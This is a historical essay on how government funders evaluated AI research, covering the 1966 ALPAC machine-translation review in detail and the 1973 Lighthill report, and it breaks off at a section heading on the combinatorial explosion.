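# How governments have measured AI progress, and what went wrong

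## What funders needed to know and how they tried to measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build systems that can do things people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. Private money paid for some of the earliest work. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. But governments soon became the main funders. The US Air Force paid for nearly all of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. From the 1960s to the 1990s, a single military agency supplied most of the American support for AI, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a history by the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies.

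Someone in each government had to decide whether to keep paying, and that meant judging how the research was going. Officials commissioned experiments, asked eminent scientists for reviews, set numerical targets, watched demonstrations, offered prizes and ran yearly tests on shared data. Since 2023 governments have also tested commercial AI models that they did not pay for, mainly to learn what dangers the models might bring. Five public bodies appear again and again in this history:

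- The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) is the US Defense Department's funder of high-risk technology, founded in 1958 after the Soviet launch of Sputnik and known for most of the time since 1972 as DARPA, with a D for Defense.
- Britain's Science Research Council distributed public money for university science, AI included.
- Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) steered the country's industrial policy and launched the Fifth Generation computer project in 1982.
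- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, is the US measurement agency and has run tests of speech and language systems with DARPA.
- The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

### Why a funder cannot simply look

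Researchers know more about their work than their funders do. David Guston, a scholar of science policy, called this the problem of delegation in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, a 2000 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, and explained it with two ideas from insurance. The people keenest to buy health insurance are often those who expect to fall ill, and they know more about their health than the insurer does. A funder choosing among researchers likewise knows less about them than they know about themselves. Fire insurance can give an owner a reason to burn the building down, and a funder that cannot see inside a laboratory has trouble telling whether researchers are struggling with a hard problem or not trying hard enough. Insurers use doctors and investigators to check on the people they cover, but on Guston's account the US government did little checking of this kind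 for decades after the Second World War. It trusted scientists to police themselves and assumed that research would produce benefits automatically.

Jerry Hobbs worked at SRI, a Californian research institute with DARPA contracts. In *Some Notes on Performance Evaluation for Natural Language Systems* (2004), which describes systems of the 1980s, he argued that administrators have to rely on specialists to evaluate a language system, just as they would for a new aeroplane. But the specialists in a small field usually work in it and compete for the same money. An outsider has no such stake but may know very little about the field. James Lighthill, the mathematician whose 1973 survey of AI strongly influenced opinion in Britain, had no expertise in the subject. Hobbs also reported that his colleagues had deep reservations about any explicit test criteria. They had good reasons, although people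 who may soon be tested tend to look for objections.

The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) concluded that measuring the benefits of federal computing research is difficult and perhaps impossible, partly because decades often pass between the research and a product. Much of the output is knowledge or trained people, which sales figures don't measure. Some results can't be used until an unrelated invention arrives, as computer graphics couldn't until there was suitable hardware, and a project that misses its goal may still produce lessons for the next one. James and Janet Baker began working on speech recognition as graduate students in 1970, and their company released its general-purpose program for continuous dictation in 1997. A DARPA programme manager, who typically serves three to five years, would have left long before a result that took 27 years.

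Agencies that look for breakthroughs also face a statistical problem. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can measure how often one-in-a-thousand ideas occur on the timescale of a political decision. Suppose an agency backs 50 projects a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of transforming its field. After five years it has backed 250 projects, and the chance that none has succeeded is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78%. Even an agency doing its job perfectly would usually have no breakthrough to show by then.

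In the early 1960s ARPA's managers were under little pressure to show results from AI research. Project MAC, a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own formal programme, so the Defense Department and Congress had a separate budget line to examine. In the same year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the military to research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. According to the National Research Council, money for the leading AI laboratories hardly fell at first, but the demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Guston dates the end of trust in American science generally to around 1980, about ten years after AI researchers felt the change.

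### Four questions that funders ran together

When an official asks whether research is working, the question may mean any of four things:

- Does the system work now?
- Is the field advancing?
- Will the technology become useful?
- Is it worth its cost?

The answers can differ for the same project on the same day. Hobbs gave an example from the problem of working out what a pronoun refers to. A simple method that looks only at grammar might get 90% of test cases right, while a method that reasons about meaning gets 40%. The simple method works better now, but it may have reached its limit, and the other may have room to overtake it. A funder who wants the field to advance might therefore sensibly back the method with the lower score.

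A method's potential is a matter of opinion. Hobbs proposed that experts should grade each method as simple, intermediate or sophisticated and report its score alongside the grade. Speech recognition shows how such grades could mislead. The Bakers ignored most of what other researchers thought essential, such as knowledge of who was speaking and what they might be trying to say, and relied on the statistics of which sounds and words follow one another. Experts might well have given their approach a low grade, but it soon outperformed its competitors, and the most effective speech products of the 1990s used similar statistical techniques.

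Usefulness is also different from progress in the laboratory. Hobbs warned that demonstrations often impress people for the wrong reasons, and that systems put into real use often fail to catch on for reasons unrelated to their promise. A program may handle grammar better than any before it and still be useless in an office because its vocabulary is too small. *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing*, a 1990s survey by Hirschman and Thompson, distinguishes performance evaluation from adequacy evaluation. Performance evaluation compares similar systems, such as two versions of one technology. Adequacy evaluation tests whether a system will do what a particular user needs, how well and at what cost, much as a consumer magazine tests cars. The big American tests of the time were all performance evaluations, partly because ARPA funded some of them and cared more about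 technology than applications. They could show that error rates were falling, but were much less useful to someone deciding whether to buy a system.

Judging whether a system is worth its cost requires comparing it with what people already do. A poor machine translation may be a bargain if it is nearly free and the reader only wants the gist. If human translators are plentiful and cheap, even a good machine translation may be a waste of money. For research, the calculation has to include knowledge that may prove useful in a different area, and nobody knows how to put a price on that.

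DARPA has long had a tool for keeping these matters separate. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a project, and the agency still uses them as the *Heilmeier Catechism*. Separate questions cover how people do the thing today, who would care if the project succeeded, what it would cost and how long it would take. Only the last is about the mid-term and final "exams" that would check for success. A project can pass its exams and still have no good answer to "who cares?", and the reverse also happens. Much of the trouble in this history came from officials who took a poor result on one question as the answer to the others.

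### The basic terms

A milestone is a result that a programme promises to reach by a stated date. Under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, DARPA made more use of "go/no-go" milestones and ended projects that missed one.

Often the milestone includes a pass-fail target, a numerical level of performance, fixed in advance, that decides whether a programme has succeeded or may continue. British learner drivers, for example, have to read a number plate from 20 metres. Fixing the target stops anyone from changing it afterwards, but it also means that someone has to choose the number before the work begins, when they know least about it.

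A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A school that gives every class the same fifty spelling words each June can compare classes with each other and this year with last. In AI, the tasks might be school mathematics problems, scored by whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds the ability that the tasks stand for, which is easy to forget. The school uses the fifty words to find out whether the children can spell.

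Validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. If the teacher reads the fifty words aloud in a noisy hall, the scores will partly reflect hearing. Such faults are common in AI benchmarks and hard to spot from a benchmark's name. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of the articles introducing them offered any evidence of validity, and just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models alike. The accuracy ranking on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A correlation can't settle what a test measures, but this one suggests that a good BBQ score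 may reflect good reasoning. BBQ is the only bias result that developers publish for many recent commercial models.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes an example from England, where the government wanted ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes. From 2002, it used published star ratings to shame services that missed the target, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. The number of services meeting the target rose from 3 of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Inspectors then found that staff in about a third of the services had "corrected" recorded times, in some services so heavily that the graph of response times had a spike at exactly 8 minutes.

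Pressure to meet the target distorted the measure, but it also got ambulances to patients faster. The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections added at most 6% to a service's result, while performance had risen by up to 20%, so most of the improvement was real. Wales had the same target without the public shaming, missed it year after year, and responded by lowering it to 65% and then 60%. Research funders face the same trade-off. Hirschman and Thompson wrote that researchers in their own field may avoid risks because a good score has come to matter more than good research.

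An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI, when good projects can lose funding along with bad ones because funders have lost confidence in the whole field. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recalled a boom in the late 1970s, then a bust and a long winter, until Charles Wayne of DARPA revived funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. Other accounts blame evaluations for starting the winters, and historians dispute the extent to which the winters were real.

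### Two ways to be wrong

A funder reviewing a programme can stop work that would have succeeded or continue work that will fail. Companies that develop new products face the same risks. *The PDMA Handbook of New Product Development* advises them to stop doomed projects quickly, because each stage tends to cost much more than the one before (see "Why Are Good Gate Decisions Vital?").

Continuing to fund a programme makes sense when its probability of success is greater than the remaining cost divided by the value of success. If a programme needs another $15 million, the amount DARPA committed to speech understanding over five years from 1971, and success would be worth $150 million, the break-even probability is 10%. A disappointing test that lowers the estimated chance of success from 30% to 15% is important evidence, but the funder should still carry on. A failed test is a reason to stop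 only if it lowers the probability below the break-even point, which is very low for a very valuable technology. Azoulay and colleagues make the same point about whole portfolios, where one success can justify many failures.

The calculation leaves out other uses of the money, and V is mostly guesswork, so an agency cannot rely on it alone to make the decision. But it does explain why a strict pass-fail target suits some programmes badly. A higher target ends more of the hopeless projects but also more of the promising ones, and a lower target does the opposite. Reducing both errors at once requires a more informative test.

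Officials also have more reason to fear funding a programme that fails than stopping one that would have worked. Years of funding a failure leave invoices and perhaps lead to a hearing in Congress, while usually nobody finds out that a cancelled programme would have succeeded. Speech recognition is a partial exception, because companies such as IBM kept working on it after DARPA stopped in 1976, and products reached the shops in the 1990s. Even there, it is hard to say that DARPA was wrong. Others paid for the work, DARPA returned to it in 1984, and no one can know how much sooner the products would have arrived if the agency had stayed.

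### The cases in date order

The entries for American programmes up to the 1990s draw mainly on the National Research Council. "Decision" means what the funder or government did next, whether or not the measurement caused it.

| Programme | Years | Kind of measurement | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, US agencies | 1964–66 | Expert committee, with commissioned experiments and cost comparisons | Agencies cut their support |
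| Speech Understanding Research, DARPA | 1971–76 | Numerical targets set in advance | DARPA ended the programme without the planned five-year follow-on |
| AI research in Britain, Science Research Council | 1973 | Review by one outside scientist, James Lighthill | British support narrowed, though historians dispute how far; DARPA moved money out of robotics |
| Fifth Generation project, MITI | 1982–92 | Expert review at a closing workshop | MITI ended the main project and paid for a short follow-on |
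| Strategic Computing, including a self-driving land vehicle, DARPA | From 1983 | Staged demonstrations with milestones | Emphasis in US high-performance computing shifted away from AI |
| Speech and language research, DARPA with NIST | Since 1986 | Repeated tests on shared data | DARPA kept funding the work well into the late 1990s |
| Self-driving vehicle races, DARPA | 2004–07 | Open contests with prizes | DARPA repeated the desert race in 2005, then held an urban one in 2007 |
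| Frontier AI models, UK AI Security Institute and others | Since 2023 | Tests of what a model can do | Results go to developers and ministers; no research grant depends on them |
| AI safety frameworks and laws | Since 2023 | Thresholds of capability or training computation | A model that crosses a threshold brings its developer extra duties |

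## Commissioned experiments and cost comparisons: machine translation, 1964 to 1966

On 7 January 1954 an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into an IBM computer in New York, which printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who had organised the demonstration with IBM, predicted that in five years, perhaps three, computers might well be translating several languages in important fields. Ten years later the American agencies that had paid for the research turned to a committee to find out whether it was working. The committee's report, known as the ALPAC report, is probably still the most famous evaluation of machine translation.

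### What the 1954 program could do

The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian stems and endings. Each dictionary entry gave one or two English equivalents and some code numbers, which determined when the program checked a neighbouring entry before choosing a word or changing the word order. For example, the Russian preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of". Its code made the program check the preceding word. If that word was *nauka*, "science", the program found the number 242 in its entry, chose the second equivalent and printed "science of".

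Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin had picked the sixty or so sentences, which were mostly on organic chemistry. They included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins worked through the dictionary entries that Garvin later published. He found that with more vocabulary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal." But for the general-interest sentences, which the newspapers liked best, Garvin had written many of the codes to make those particular sentences translate well.

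Dostert called his program a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. Most newspapers mentioned how small it was, but many people outside the field still thought that good automatic translation was close. Hutchins judged that government agencies accepted the optimistic forecasts far too uncritically. The demonstration won Georgetown about $400,000 over three years from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which later gave nearly $1.5 million more. Research groups started up elsewhere in America, in Europe and in the Soviet Union. The Georgetown researchers studied the demonstration's 1954 coding scheme for a few months, then abandoned it.

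### A committee with a practical question

By 1963 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, which first met in April 1964. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who published an attack on speech recognition research in 1969. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett (who resigned within the year), the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation.

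*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reports that Hays and Oettinger had left machine translation because its progress disappointed them. They knew the subject first-hand, but people who have given up on a field are not neutral about it. Researchers still active in the field testified to the committee but had no vote.

The committee's most important decision, made at the start, was to judge machine translation on its practical benefits. *Language and Machines* (1966), its report for the National Academy of Sciences, named two grounds on which agencies could justify paying for this research. The field might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's work, or the research might clearly promise to cut costs soon, improve performance or meet an operational need. The committee chose the second test because it concluded that the agencies had mostly been paying for practical results.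 That was a fair reading of why the money had been spent, but judging the field on its practical benefits meant that nobody on the committee had to find out how fast it was advancing.

The committee compared machine translation with human translators and found that human translators were plentiful. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau that sent work to specialists translating part-time at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. About 500 more had registered for work in Washington, where the employment service had no open request for a full-time translator. No intelligence organisation that the committee met was asking for more money for human translation. Some agencies complained of a lack of translators, but when the committee asked again, most of those that confirmed the complaint blamed a lack of authorised posts. The committee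 wrote that there was no point trying to meet a "nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation".

### Carroll's experiment

The committee needed a measure of translation quality to compare machines with people, and the government had no reliable one. In *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, Sheila Pfafflin (1965) had tested how well people understood passages from a Russian engineering journal, some translated by machine and some by humans. But this method requires a separate set of questions for each text, and one set may be harder than another. The committee paid Carroll to develop a procedure that would work for any translation.

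John Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, used six complete translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, *Machine and Thought*. Three were by people, one published and two dictated quickly, and three were by computer programs. He took four passages on different subjects and drew 36 sentences at random from each, for a total of 144. He then shuffled the translated sentences into six sets, so that each rater saw every sentence once, in one of its translations. Raters knew that machines had produced some of the translations, but not which.

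He used two groups of 18 raters. One consisted of Harvard science students with high verbal test scores and no Russian. The other consisted of people who read Russian well, several of them professional translators. Three people from each group rated each version of each sentence, on two scales:

- Intelligibility ran from 1, "hopelessly unintelligible", to 9, "perfectly clear". At 5, a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study.
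- Fidelity, meaning faithfulness to the original, was harder to score directly, so Carroll turned the question round. The rater first read the translation and then the Russian original (or, for the students, a careful English version of it), and judged how much the original added. A score of 9 meant that the original completely changed the meaning, so the translation was bad. A score of 1 meant that it added nothing.

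Carroll had built the scales by sorting about 200 practice sentences into nine piles and adjusting the piles until the steps from one to the next looked equal. Raters also timed themselves with a stopwatch as they read and scored each sentence for intelligibility.

| Translation | Mean intelligibility, rated by the students |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, dictated quickly | 8.21 |
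| Human, dictated quickly by another translator | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C | 4.73 |

The gap between human and machine translations was far too large to be chance. Ranking the translations by fidelity or by rating time gave almost exactly the same order, and raters took about twice as long over machine-translated sentences as over human ones. The raters who knew Russian scored everything slightly higher but put the translations in much the same order. The three measurements could have disagreed, so the fact that they agreed is good evidence that Carroll was measuring something real.

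The averages hide some overlap between human and machine translations. On one sentence, a program was more faithful than the published human translation. The careful English version was "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton." The published translation read "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", which is fluent but means something else. The students gave it 8.33 for intelligibility but judged that the original added a good deal to it (5.67). The program produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", which scored only 7.00 for intelligibility, but the original added much less to it (2.00).

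Carroll's experiment was better designed than most AI evaluations for decades afterwards, but it had limits that matter for how the committee used it. Raters saw single sentences in random order, while a scientist reading an article has the surrounding text and often equations and figures. Carroll also left out sentences containing formulas. All the sentences came from one book, so the scores may not apply to other texts, such as a chemistry paper.

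### Reading and correcting machine output

In a 1965 study for the Air Force, D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research tested whole documents instead. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio had been running a machine translation service since February 1964 that translated about 100,000 Russian words a day. Human editors corrected, or "post-edited", the output before it went to readers. Orr and Small gave people the same Russian documents in three forms: translated by a person, translated by the Air Force system and post-edited, and translated by the system without editing. The table gives the losses the committee reported, compared with human translation.

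| Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers of raw output clearly lost something, but they could read it, and at a much better pace than Carroll's stopwatches would suggest.

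Post-editing only makes sense if it is quicker or easier than translating from scratch. The committee sent 23 translators one excerpt from *Machine and Thought* to translate and a machine translation of another excerpt to correct. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. Eight found post-editing harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one was undecided between "easier" and "the same".

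The average hides a difference between fast and slow translators that would have been useful to anyone running a translation office. The four fastest translators produced 34% less when they switched to post-editing, and the four slowest produced 37% more. Some of this difference is probably a statistical artefact, because the committee had ranked translators by their speed on one task, and anyone who had an unusually good or bad day on it would tend to be closer to average on the other. The two excerpts may also have differed in difficulty. Still, a fast translator can easily lose time fixing a machine's sentence, and most of the translators who found post-editing harder were in the faster half.

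The main text included almost none of this. The committee admitted that it found post-editing hard to assess, then quoted at length from a Physics Today article by R. T. Beyer, who was not one of the 23. Beyer had spent at least as much time editing as a fresh translation would have taken, and he compared the machine's language to pidgin English. The committee added that post-editing took as long as translation and that people were willing to do it for less money, but it reported the even split in opinion only in an appendix. Hutchins rightly objects that the committee emphasised the negative side of an inconclusive study. The committee did, however, mention in the same paragraph Air Force figures in which post-editing was faster than in-house translation.

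### Counting the readers' time

To compare costs, the committee imagined an agency with 50 analysts, each reading 1,000 words of Russian a day, or 11 million words a year in total. It estimated the cost of each way of translating this text into English, mostly from figures that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little had collected at the Foreign Technology Division.

| Method | Quality, in the committee's view | Cost per year |
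|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Unedited machine output | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |
| Post-edited machine output | Fair | $400,000 |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

Post-edited output did badly here because the agency would need about 14 post-editors who knew Russian, and it might as well have them translate. Unedited output, on the other hand, looks like a bargain. The committee's answer was that a bad translation also costs its readers time, and that someone has to pay for the time. In words, its equation was:

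Saving from machine output = (cost of human translation − cost of machine output) − (number of readers × hourly cost of a reader × extra reading time)

The National Academy of Sciences report compares costs per 1,000 Russian words. The Joint Publications Research Service charged the equivalent of $21.60, and unedited machine output cost $7.63, which was $13.97 less. Good English took 0.08 hours per 1,000 words to read, at 200 words a minute, and the committee assumed from Carroll's experiment that raw output took twice as long. An analyst cost $10 an hour, so the extra 0.08 hours cost 80 cents for each reader.

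Raw machine output saved $13.17 per 1,000 words with one reader and $5.97 with ten. Each additional reader reduced the saving by $0.80, so the break-even point was about 17.5 readers ($13.97 divided by $0.80), which later accounts usually round to 20. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations. If each copy had one reader, machine output would have lost about $126 per 1,000 words.

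The analysis was clever because it counted the user's time, which cost comparisons often omit and which decided the result here. But the 80-cent figure is poorly supported. Carroll's raters had timed themselves reading *and rating* isolated sentences, which isn't the same as reading a document. Orr and Small had timed people reading documents and found them 21% slower, not 100%, and the committee printed that result in its main text. Using 21% in the equation moves the break-even point from 17.5 readers to somewhere between 65 and 85, depending on whether "21% slower" refers to the time taken or the speed.

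The committee also made an error in the other direction. It combined prices per 1,000 Russian words with reading times per 1,000 English words, although it estimated that a Russian text grows by 35% in English. Correcting that alone would lower the break-even point to about 13. The equation also assigns no cost to misunderstanding, and Orr and Small's readers understood considerably less of the raw output. The broad conclusion still holds, since human translation was cheaper on any of these assumptions for a document with 175 actual readers. But nobody knew how many of the 175 copies were read. The committee suspected that agencies were producing translations nobody read, and recommended an investigation.

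Unedited output was cheaper for documents with a single reader, even by the committee's own figures. The members set this aside because such documents were only about a tenth of the agency's volume, which they thought too little to justify a computer facility. They also knew of two attempts to give analysts unedited output, both of which had gone badly.

They judged the method they favored less strictly. Computer-made glossaries, which list the technical terms in a document with their translations, got the top grade in the table. The idea came from the West German armed forces, who had tried it on four translators. Working without a glossary took 66% more time on average, and using one cut errors by a third. The results were promising, but the sample was tiny. The $310,000 estimate assumed that glossaries would halve the translators' salary bill, and it left out the cost of the computer and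 the typists who keyed in its input.

### Unfair comparisons

The committee thought the Air Force was paying more for worse translations, and wondered why. It had asked six science editors and the owner of a translation agency to rank ten translations, five from the Joint Publications Research Service and five from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division. The Research Service scored 2,350 points and the Division 1,500. But one of the Division's five was a rough human draft, which came last by a long way, and the ten translations were of ten different texts. Carroll's own statistical check, printed with the results, found that the difference could fairly easily be chance. The committee included none of these reservations in the main text, where it called the Research Service's work "superior". An appendix adds that the work cost less than half as much. Measured in the same units, it cost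 60% as much, which is still a good reason to prefer it.

The committee made a more damaging comparison with the 1954 demonstration. It printed samples from four recent systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets", and another gave the reader a choice of "earth/land/soil". Directly below, the committee listed eleven sentences that it attributed to the 1954 program, such as "They prepare ammonite", and noted that the older output was more readable.

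The early output was more readable because Dostert and Garvin had built their program for sentences like these. The 1966 samples came from systems translating a real article, and their developers had no chance to add its vocabulary to the dictionaries first. According to Hutchins, two of the four systems were also still experimental prototypes, which the committee did not mention. One of them was a forerunner of SYSTRAN, later a widely used commercial system. Anyone who took the comparison at face value would conclude that ten years of research had made machine translation worse. The committee did say that the early sentences were "simple or selected", and it was right that such demonstrations had been deceptive, but it still used one as the standard for judging later systems.

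Hutchins also criticises the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies reading Russian, and ignoring commerce and industry in an expanding world economy. The narrow scope was reasonable for the three American agencies that had asked for the advice, since they mostly wanted translations from Russian. But English speakers needed translation less than almost anyone, since about three-quarters of the papers listed in one physics abstracting journal were already in English. The finding that Washington had enough translators from Russian did not show whether translation was adequate for other users, such as a Japanese manufacturer with manuals to sell in ten countries.

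The figure people quote most often is the "some $20 million" that the government had spent on machine translation in ten years. The committee's table adds up to $19.8 million, but Hutchins puts the amount that went to American machine translation research nearer $12–13 million. Some of his deductions are easy to check. The table includes $1.36 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, $101,250 for a group in England, about $35,000 for conferences and $59,000 for ALPAC itself. These items come to less than $1.6 million. Most of the remaining difference depends on his view that perhaps as much as two-thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million went on computer equipment, which is plausible but much less certain. The total was probably too high, though by how much is unclear. The error hardly mattered for the agencies' decision, because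 money already spent is no reason to stop or to continue.

### "Not useful now" and "no prospect"

The committee concluded that there was no useful machine translation of general scientific text and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of any. The evidence for one conclusion was much stronger than the evidence for the other.

The committee was basically right about the state of the technology in 1966. The evidence from Carroll's raters, Orr and Small's readers and the Air Force's accounts was all unfavourable to the machines, and Hutchins, the report's most careful critic, agrees that the quality was poor and did not justify the money. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed post-editors to produce usable text. The Air Force's machine service took 109 days to deliver an average document, while outside contractors usually took 65 days, plus a little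 more for longer texts. Georgetown had also installed working systems at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European nuclear research centre in Italy, but the committee does not list either place among its witnesses. Scientists who used the raw output every day might have helped the committee judge its value, though only very favourable testimony would have changed the overall picture.

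A single round of measurements can't show a trend, so the committee could not use its results to judge machine translation's prospects. To learn whether the technology was improving, it would have needed scores from at least two dates, on similar texts and the same scale. All it had was the comparison with 1954, which suggested a decline for reasons unrelated to progress. Carroll's own data faintly hint at improvement, since he described the lowest-scoring program as an early attempt, but the three programs were different systems, so their scores can't show the rate of improvement. Carroll had built the instrument needed to measure it, and in his summary for the committee he suggested using it on later systems to see how closely they approached human translators.

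The remaining evidence was expert opinion, which was less gloomy than the report's reputation suggests. Victor Yngve, who led the machine translation group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed with Pierce that current output was useless without post-editing and probably uneconomical with it. He thought that adequate translation would require a machine to "understand" its text and that the basic knowledge for this was missing. He wrote that it was "anybody's guess" how long it would take to acquire that knowledge. But he was convinced that automatic translation would be feasible some day, and he expected it to be economical once it was possible, because computers were quickly getting cheaper and better.

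Taken literally, "no immediate or predictable prospect" is a fair summary of that, because nobody could predict when useful machine translation would arrive. But the public and many scientists took the phrase to mean "no prospect". The evidence supported telling the agencies to stop buying machine translation as a service and to stop expecting savings in the next few years, but it did not support any view about the next twenty years.

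ALPAC's members wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, on its scientific merits, including experiments in translation. Before publication, another Academy committee worried that readers might take the report as a reason to end that support too, and asked Pierce to state what the field needed. He proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five research centres. That was more than the government's average annual spending on machine translation, even by ALPAC's generous count. His statement appeared at the front of the published report, but the agencies cut their support for translation research, and the report became known for ending that research.

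## Expert reviews: the Lighthill report of 1973 and Japan's Fifth Generation workshop of 1992

The machine translation committee had experiments and price lists to consider, but more often a funder just asks scientists for their opinion. Two of the best-known verdicts on AI came about this way. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, who concluded that the central part of AI research was failing. The Council published his survey with replies from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). In 1992 the managers of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project asked foreign researchers who had collaborated with them to evaluate the project, and the researchers praised it.

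### A mathematician's 39 days

In the early 1970s the Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research. The applications combined mathematics, engineering and biology, so each of the Council's specialist committees saw only part of the field. The two main British groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, and Edinburgh had made an expensive request for a DEC-10, the American computer that most US researchers used. Brian Flowers, the Council's chairman, decided to get a general view of the field from someone with no stake in it.

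Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was an authority on fluid flow. He spent two months reading, talking to researchers and writing them letters. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found the estimate of his expenses, £491.40 for 39 days' work. Lighthill himself called the result a "highly personal view", meant to help lay members of the Council before they studied the specialist reports.

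Lighthill thanked about fifty people by name, but he ran no tests and cited hardly any papers. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robot. Michie also said that five leading Americans on the list had not given their views, and that Lighthill had only read their work. This was a serious gap because American researchers had at least twenty times the resources of the British. Lighthill left his comments on particular British projects out of the published version, so outsiders couldn't check his judgement of the work the Council was paying for.

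Lighthill's independence is also open to question. Agar found that the Council had given him a preliminary steer, although the report looked like one man's free opinion. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer" and mentions the Council's worries about cost. Lighthill may well have reached the same conclusions anyway, since they fit his long-held views about research. But a funder learns less from a review when it picks a reviewer with known views and hints at the answer it expects.

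### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose:

- Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that would replace people at specific jobs, such as reading handwriting, recognising speech, translating or assembling products.
- Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, covered models of the brain and mind that scientists could compare with data from biology and psychology.
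- Category B, building robots, covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. He included programs that played chess or reasoned about coloured blocks on a table.

B also stood for "bridge". Lighthill thought this work was justified mainly by what it could contribute to A and C, and that the case for treating AI as a single field depended on it.

Lighthill found respectable achievements in categories A (advanced automation) and C (computer-based studies of the central nervous system), though fewer than researchers had hoped. He judged automation against what engineers had done by ordinary methods in the same years, a demanding standard. One British company had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had convinced the safety authorities that the system would fail less than once in 10 million landings.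 AI researchers had found even printed letters surprisingly hard for a machine to read. Lighthill wrote that large spending on the recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and he cited ALPAC's report as evidence that machine translation had failed.

The successful programs relied on human knowledge of their subjects. DENDRAL, an American program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, did well because its developers had built in detailed knowledge of chemistry. Chess programs had reached the level of an English county club player by using human knowledge of what makes a position good. Programs meant to solve any kind of problem had been disappointing. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever", and predicted that over the next 25 years AI would split up, with the useful parts joining the fields that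 used them.

Some of Lighthill's correspondents had told him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He was right to doubt them, but he also refused to base any research decision on what might happen after 2000, because he thought such speculation too uncertain. General-purpose systems that learn from large bodies of knowledge arrived in the 2020s, so a forecast limited to the twentieth century could be correct and still leave out most of the value of the research.

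Lighthill could also be unfair. He speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, and noted that most robots played with bricks and puzzles like children. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

### The combinatorial explosion

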